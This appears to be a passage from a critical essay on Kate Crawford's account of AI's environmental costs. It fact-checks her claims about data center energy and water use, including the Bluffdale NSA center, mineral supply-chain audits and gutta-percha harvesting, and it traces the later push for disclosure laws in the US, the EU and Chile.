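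Strubell now describes AI's energy use as small but urgent. Samaras and colleagues expect AI and data centers to account for 22 percent of the growth in American electricity demand over the next decade, less than half the share they expect from electric vehicles. But data centers are arriving faster and clustering in a few places, such as Virginia, where they already use about a quarter of the electricity.

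### Energy per prompt

By 2025 many people had heard that a chatbot prompt uses ten times as much energy as a web search. The comparison is usually based on about 3 watt-hours for a prompt and 0.3 for a search, the latter a figure Google published in 2009. The 3 watt-hour estimate is out of date for short text answers. Kauf's chart of the energy used by a simple text query goes up to only 0.4 watt-hours. The IEA calculates that replacing every conventional web search with a simple AI query would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 percent of the electricity data centers use.

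According to the IEA, making videos, working through hard problems and running AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. Kauf's scale for agents goes up to 60 watt-hours, enough to run a 10-watt light bulb for six hours. "Ten times a search" is therefore too high for a quick question and much too low for an agent that spends hours writing software.

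AI's total energy use can rise even as each task becomes more efficient, because people are using AI more and for more demanding work. The IEA says the energy needed for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Crawford warned in 2021 that the industry's habit of using ever more computation would seriously affect the environment. She was writing about training, but the same habit now drives the growth in inference, the computation a trained model does each time someone uses it.

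### Bluffdale

Crawford's example of water use is the National Security Agency's data center in Bluffdale, Utah. She writes that local journalists wanted to check an estimate that it used 1.7 million gallons a day, but the agency initially refused to share the data, claiming its water use was a matter of national security. She doesn't say what the journalists eventually found, although the figures had been public since 2014.

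The estimate was for the most water the center might need. KSL's *New Utah NSA center requires 1.7M gallons of water daily to operate* reported that newer estimates were closer to half that amount. ThinkProgress reported that the city redacted the figures when The Salt Lake Tribune asked for its records. Utah's State Records Committee voted 5–0 in March 2014 to release them, according to Gizmodo.

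The center's water use had peaked in July 2013 at 6.2 million gallons for the month, or about 200,000 a day, according to the records, the Associated Press reported. One explanation was that the center wasn't fully running yet. Another, which the engineer Mark Monroe gave to Data Center Knowledge, was that designers plan for the hottest hour of the hottest day with every server busy, and average use may be only 20 to 30 percent of that peak.

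Later records support Monroe. The center used 128 million gallons in the year to May 2022, according to the Standard-Examiner, and 126 million in the year to September 2025, according to Grist. Both work out to about 350,000 gallons a day, a fifth of the famous estimate.

Crawford also writes that the city agreed to sell the agency water at well below the average rate. The agreed price was $2.05 per thousand gallons, when other large customers typically paid $3.25 for heavy use. But the agency also had to pay a monthly minimum. In February 2014 it paid about $32,000 for 2.8 million gallons, or more than $11 per thousand.

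The Bluffdale center is a good example of official secrecy about water, but it provides little evidence about AI. Security experts described it as a storehouse for intercepted calls, emails and other records.

### The dispute over water

At Harvard, Crawford called the water costs of AI "ongoing and very serious" and said the tech industry was running a campaign to dispute them. Companies have an interest in playing down their water use, but some environmentalists also think the concern is overblown. Ben Abbott, an ecologist who founded a movement to refill the Great Salt Lake, told Grist that data centers use far less water than Utah's lawns and farms. He said the issue deserves attention but "it's not something that should start our hair on fire."

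The comparison with other water users supports Abbott. A golf resort in southern Utah used 307 million gallons in a year, more than twice as much as the Bluffdale data center. One planned data center campus has rights to more than 3 billion gallons of groundwater a year, but its owner plans to use much less. The campus would also replace farmland, and Abbott thinks that replacing water-intensive alfalfa fields with servers could save water.

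Newer cooling systems can use very little water. Novva, a data center company near Salt Lake City, recirculates the same water through closed pipes. Its campus used 3 million gallons in a year, two thirds of it for landscaping. The company's chief executive estimates that evaporative cooling would have used 250 million gallons.

Closed cooling systems need more electricity, however, and many power plants also use water. The Blackshear Times quotes Consumer Reports as finding that generating electricity for data centers takes even more water than cooling them. An estimate that counts only cooling can therefore make a data center appear to use almost no water, even when its electricity demand increases water use at a power plant elsewhere.

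National totals can also hide local shortages. The environmental group Ceres estimates that data centers around Phoenix use about 385 million gallons a year for cooling, not much more than the Utah golf resort. Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, used a similar amount in 2021, 355 million gallons, but that was about a quarter of all the water used in the city of 16,000, according to Fortune (2026). The Phoenix region is already short of water, and Ceres expects data centers there to use 3.7 billion gallons a year for cooling once all the planned ones are running. Grist reports that almost a third of American data centers are in areas with high or extremely high water stress.

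Evaporative cooling uses the most water in hot weather, when households and farms also need more, so even a modest yearly total can strain a town's supply in July. Many new data centers are fairly close to cities, although Crawford writes that most data centers are far from major population centers. Kauf found that 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States are within 65 kilometers (about 40 miles) of a city of at least 100,000 people.

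## How the costs are hidden, and who took up the argument

Crawford's first explanation for why people overlook the costs of computing is distance. She claims that most data centers are far from major population centers.

### Distance

Crawford takes the idea from nineteenth-century San Francisco. Following the historical geographer Gray Brechin, she describes a city built on gold and silver from California and Nevada. Engineers adapted the pulleys that lowered miners into shafts for use in office elevators, and Brechin suggests thinking of the skyscrapers as mines turned upside down. Crawford quotes a tourist who wrote in 1869 that tornado, flood, earthquake and volcano combined "could hardly make greater havoc" than the gold-washing. Visitors to the goldfields could see the damage, but people in the city could spend the money without going there.

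This fits the mines in the chapter well, since few people who own a phone will ever see Baotou or Bangka, but it fits data centers badly. Crawford herself puts them in deserts or "semi-industrial exurbs", and an exurb is the outer edge of a city. She looked at the Bluffdale data center from a cul-de-sac in the neighboring suburbs. The world's largest cluster of data centers is in northern Virginia, on the outskirts of Washington.

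*Environmental brief*, a paper on Bowdoin College's website, cites a 2021 study by Siddik and colleagues which found that the arid West and Southwest have only 20 percent of American data centers but account for 70 percent of the industry's effect on water scarcity. Some new projects are remote. Harvard Design Magazine describes the Stratos Project, which developers plan to build on 40,000 acres in a rural Utah valley. At full capacity it would draw 9 gigawatts, twice as much electricity as the whole state uses now.

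A simpler reason most data centers are easy to overlook is that they look like warehouses. Crawford makes this point too, comparing Bluffdale to a giant storage container joined to a government office block and noting that a building full of servers pollutes far less visibly than a coal plant's smokestack. Her argument would lose little without the claim about distance.

### Suppliers, smelters and secrets

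It is hard to find out which mines supplied the materials in a computer. Crawford traces the supply chain backward from Philips, the Dutch electronics company, which has tens of thousands of suppliers. Those suppliers depend on thousands of component makers, who get their metal from dozens of smelters. The smelters buy from an unknown number of traders, who deal with both legal and illegal mines.

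The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tried to make companies trace part of this chain. Companies using gold, tin, tungsten or tantalum from the region around Congo had to report where the metal came from and whether its sale funded armed groups. Crawford introduces the law as regulating some of the seventeen rare earths, but none of these four metals is a rare earth.

Critics faulted Intel and Apple for auditing only the smelters, not the mines. Smelters are a practical place to start because there are far fewer of them than mines or factories. Once a smelter has melted ore from several mines together, nobody can tell the sources apart. But an auditor at a smelter has to rely on what the traders say about the ore. If middlemen have already mixed legal and illegal ore, as they do on Bangka, the paperwork can be properly filled out and still be wrong. Crawford also objects that local people often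 carried out the audits, but doesn't explain why that would make the audits less reliable.

The computer maker Dell describes the complexity of these supply chains as an almost insurmountable obstacle to conflict-free electronics. Crawford suspects that companies' ignorance of their suppliers is convenient, because it gives them "plausible deniability". Intel's experience gives her some support, because it did gain a basic understanding of its suppliers, though this took more than four years and was presumably expensive. Crawford's source for the four years is hard to trace, since her endnote only repeats the title in the previous note, "Congo's Bloody Coltan".

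Companies also keep quiet about things they do know. Crawford writes that the tech sector closely guards the energy use of its AI models. She links this secrecy to the complexity of supply chains by calling AI "another kind of megamachine". The historian Lewis Mumford developed the concept of the megamachine in the late 1960s to show that even an immense system consists of many people's work. His main modern example was the Manhattan Project, in which 130,000 people worked secretly on the atomic bomb at separate sites, often without knowing what they were building.

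The comparison blurs the important difference between deliberate secrecy and unplanned obscurity. The American military deliberately kept the bomb's workers from understanding the whole project, whereas much of the obscurity of Intel's supply chain comes from thousands of companies buying from one another. A law could make Google publish how much electricity it used to train a model, because Google can measure it, but Intel may not have the information it would need to comply with a law requiring it to name every mine.

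### Blair and the gutta-percha trees

People can also forget damage that was once obvious. Crawford ends the chapter in the ruins of Blair, a few miles from the lithium ponds at Silver Peak. In 1906 the Pittsburgh Silver Peak Gold Mining Company bought up the local mines. Speculators had already taken the land around Silver Peak, so the company laid out a new town to the north, with a railroad and the largest cyanide mill in Nevada. The cyanide poisoned the ground, the gold and silver gave out, and by 1918 hardly anyone was left. Crawford learned the story from a roadside historical marker, which the state put up to commemorate the town. Her point is that a mining company can leave poisoned ground behind when the ore runs out.

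Her other example is gutta-percha, the latex around Victorian telegraph cables. Crawford mistakenly says that a single ton of it took 900,000 trees, as does Quartz's *The story of the humble latex*. That number fits the whole transatlantic cable of 1857.

A separate calculation confirms the scale of the error. Greene (2005), in *Dark Side of Former 'Wonder' Material*, uses a yield of one and a third pounds per tree, about twice Crawford's, so a ton requires around 1,700 trees. The Atlantic cables of 1865 and 1866, with 400 pounds of latex on each of 3,960 nautical miles, required about 1.2 million trees. Greene also estimates that the 4,850 tons shipped from Borneo and Singapore in 1881 required at least eight million trees. If Crawford's figure were right, that year's shipments would have required more than four billion.

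Choo (2026), in *Supplying and sustaining the nervous system of the world (c.1850 to 1939)*, cites the historian John Tully's estimate that 88 million trees were destroyed for the global cable network. The Dutch colonial government put the number at 27 million for nearly 237,000 miles of cable. The latex flowed slowly and hardened quickly, so harvesters cut the trees down and carved rings around the trunks, which was faster than tapping them standing. Tully (2009), in *A Victorian Ecological Disaster*, concludes that this wasteful method left the wild trees "almost extinct" by the late nineteenth century.

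Crawford's account therefore holds up without its most striking number, though her statement that the tree had vanished by the early 1880s is too strong. It had nearly disappeared from Singapore and parts of the Malay Peninsula but survived elsewhere. Peter Wilkie, a botanist at the Royal Botanic Garden Edinburgh, told Quartz that it was no longer particularly endangered.

Choo's account also makes it hard to say, even in this case, how much of the damage the telegraph caused. European manufacturers were already buying gutta-percha for household goods in the 1840s, before anyone laid a cable under the sea. The most powerful man in Johor, Temenggong Daeng Ibrahim, declared a monopoly on it and forced whole Indigenous communities to move from their islands to search the forests for trees. By 1847 there were already reports that the tree was becoming hard to find. Some of this alarm may have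 helped merchants, who could charge more for a latex that buyers thought was running out.

Extracting gutta-percha for cables harmed forests and the people who lived in them for decades, but companies and governments acted only when their own supply was in danger. In 1900 the British passed laws against extracting and exporting gutta-percha on the Malay Peninsula, and the Dutch started a plantation on Java, where workers got the latex from leaves without felling the trees.

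### One word for ore and data

Crawford uses the word "extraction" for obtaining latex, lithium and the photographs that companies collect to train AI models. In a mostly favorable review, Beer asks whether anyone can think about something as vast as AI in such broad terms, or whether so many different materials become too hard to consider together.

Ore and data differ in ways that affect the argument. Copying a photograph doesn't use it up the way mining uses up a lithium deposit, and other companies can copy it too. The harm comes from what the company does with the copy, or from taking it without permission or payment. Using a single word for both problems doesn't help much in choosing a remedy, because cleaning up a valley is so different from getting permission to use a photograph.

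In an endnote to her chapter on data, Crawford addresses a related objection to "data colonialism", a term that the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejías use for the mass collection of personal data. She accepts other scholars' warning that the term can "occlude the real and ongoing harms of colonialism". One could say the same of "extraction", since describing the collection of photographs as mining can make actual mining seem like another metaphor.

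The book contains material for a reply. Crawford acknowledges that the mining behind AI is "both literal and metaphorical", and she argues that data mining drives traditional mining. That second claim doesn't depend on photographs being like ore, because companies that collect more data need more servers to store and process it, and servers contain metal. She also borrows the idea of a "planetary mine" from Mazen Labban, who argues that mining now extends into new places and activities around the world. At Harvard in 2026, she added that everything people contribute to AI systems is a form of unpaid labor, which makes her complaint about data extraction mainly about who gets paid.

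This reply is useful for examining who profits, but less useful for measuring damage, because the link between data and mining depends on how much of each metal AI uses, and its share of lithium has been small.

### The push for disclosure

Many people have objected to AI's use of energy and water without having read Crawford. Her influence is easiest to trace in work that cites her, such as Alondra Nelson's and the Bowdoin paper, or in work she took part in.

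Crawford (2024) returned to the subject of secrecy in a short article for Nature, *Generative AI's environmental costs are soaring — and mostly secret*. She wrote that reliable figures were still very hard to get, and that researchers had to piece them together from laboratory studies, limited company reports and local government data. Her best example came from a lawsuit by residents of West Des Moines, Iowa, which revealed that a cluster of data centers serving OpenAI's GPT-4 used about 6 percent of the district's water in July 2022, the month before the company finished training the model.

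That example comes closer to isolating AI's share than anything in "Earth" because it ties a particular model to a particular town's water. Crawford's article also reports that Google's water use rose 20 percent in a year and Microsoft's 34 percent as they prepared their chatbots, but those totals cover everything the companies do.

The article also discussed a bill that Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts had introduced that month. It would have required the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways to measure AI's environmental effects, and created a voluntary reporting system. Crawford called it a start but doubted that voluntary reporting would achieve much, since it depends on companies' goodwill. Axios' *Ed Markey vs AI's climate impacts* (2024) warned that such a bill could have difficulty passing without support from both parties.

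The earlier bill did not pass. In June 2026, Markey and Representative Don Beyer introduced a new version that would require AI data centers to report their impacts and fine those that failed to, according to Senator Markey's office (2026). The change matches Crawford's criticism, although that doesn't show she caused it. The new bill may also struggle to pass. The House record lists six sponsors, all Democrats (U.S. Congress, *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026*, 2026), and both chambers sent their versions to committee.

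The European Union already has a narrower rule. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption and give this information to regulators on request. The Act doesn't require them to publish it, so the rule may help regulators but gives outside researchers little new information.

### Quilicura

Crawford took a more direct part in a campaign in Quilicura, on the outskirts of Santiago, Chile. The architect Marina Otero Verzier, who was working with residents, said that data centers there, including one of Google's, had been drawing cooling water from the local wetlands. In the conversation published in Harvard Design Magazine, she recalled persuading Crawford to come to Chile about two years earlier to help pressure the government. Las Últimas Noticias, the country's most widely read newspaper, put Crawford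 on its front page under the headline that artificial intelligence is neither artificial nor intelligent.

Chile's government later invited Otero Verzier to help draft its first national plan for data centers, which it published in 2025. Officials mapped where data centers could get power without disrupting communities or ecosystems, and invited companies to build there. The plan also includes consultation with residents, and the government expects companies to provide their own clean energy. Some people feared that the industry would leave for Argentina or Mexico, but Otero Verzier says the companies stayed, partly because they valued the country's stability.

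The public had information about these data centers only because companies had to file environmental reports when they stored diesel for backup generators, and those reports also covered energy and water use. The same government that approved the plan then raised the reporting threshold above the amount of diesel that data centers store. Otero Verzier says the data centers' effects can now be documented only if the companies choose to disclose them.

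Even in Chile, which has just written a plan for the industry, disclosure can easily disappear. The plan's own future is uncertain after a change of government. Crawford brought publicity to the campaign, but Otero Verzier and the residents did most of the work.

### Crawford's view in 2026

Opposition to data centers has since spread well beyond anything Crawford took part in. She said at Harvard that local activism had delayed or canceled 25 major projects in the United States, and that she expected the subject to feature in the midterm elections. Residents' concerns vary by town and include water, electricity bills and fumes near children. Crawford allows that some of the opposition may be NIMBYism, the wish to keep an unpleasant building out of one's own neighborhood.

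Crawford thinks people focus on data centers because a data center is "the one physical, material thing you can see". In 2021 she said almost the reverse, describing data centers as part of what kept the cloud out of sight. Both can be true of different times, since a warehouse on the edge of town attracts little attention until it needs as much power as a city. But neighbors who fight a data center over its water or noise have little reason to ask about the tin and rare earths in its servers, so the mines can stay as hidden as before.

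Asked what had changed since the book, Crawford said the industry still depends on taking natural resources, data and labor, but that she couldn't have imagined how fast it would grow. She put spending on data centers at $450 billion in 2025 and a projected $680 billion in 2026. She now calls data centers the biggest infrastructure humans have ever built, and says they far exceed the Manhattan Project in money, land and energy.

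She was also surprised by how temporary data centers have become. Some companies install servers in tents or abandoned warehouses and bring in generators on trucks. Crawford compares them to hermit crabs, which move into a bigger shell and leave the old one behind. Otero Verzier explained that leaving is cheap because land and buildings make up only about 15 percent of a data center's cost, while the computers, which the company can take with it, make up 60 percent. A town could then end up in Blair's position, with an empty building and a strained water supply.

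Crawford's last concern was access to data centers. Governments increasingly treat them as military assets, she said, and researchers are quickly losing the chance to go inside and talk to the people who work there. She described a leaked proposal under which the US government could inspect foreign buyers of more than 200,000 advanced chips. Officials might then be able to enter buildings that researchers and neighbors could see only from the road, much as Crawford saw Bluffdale.
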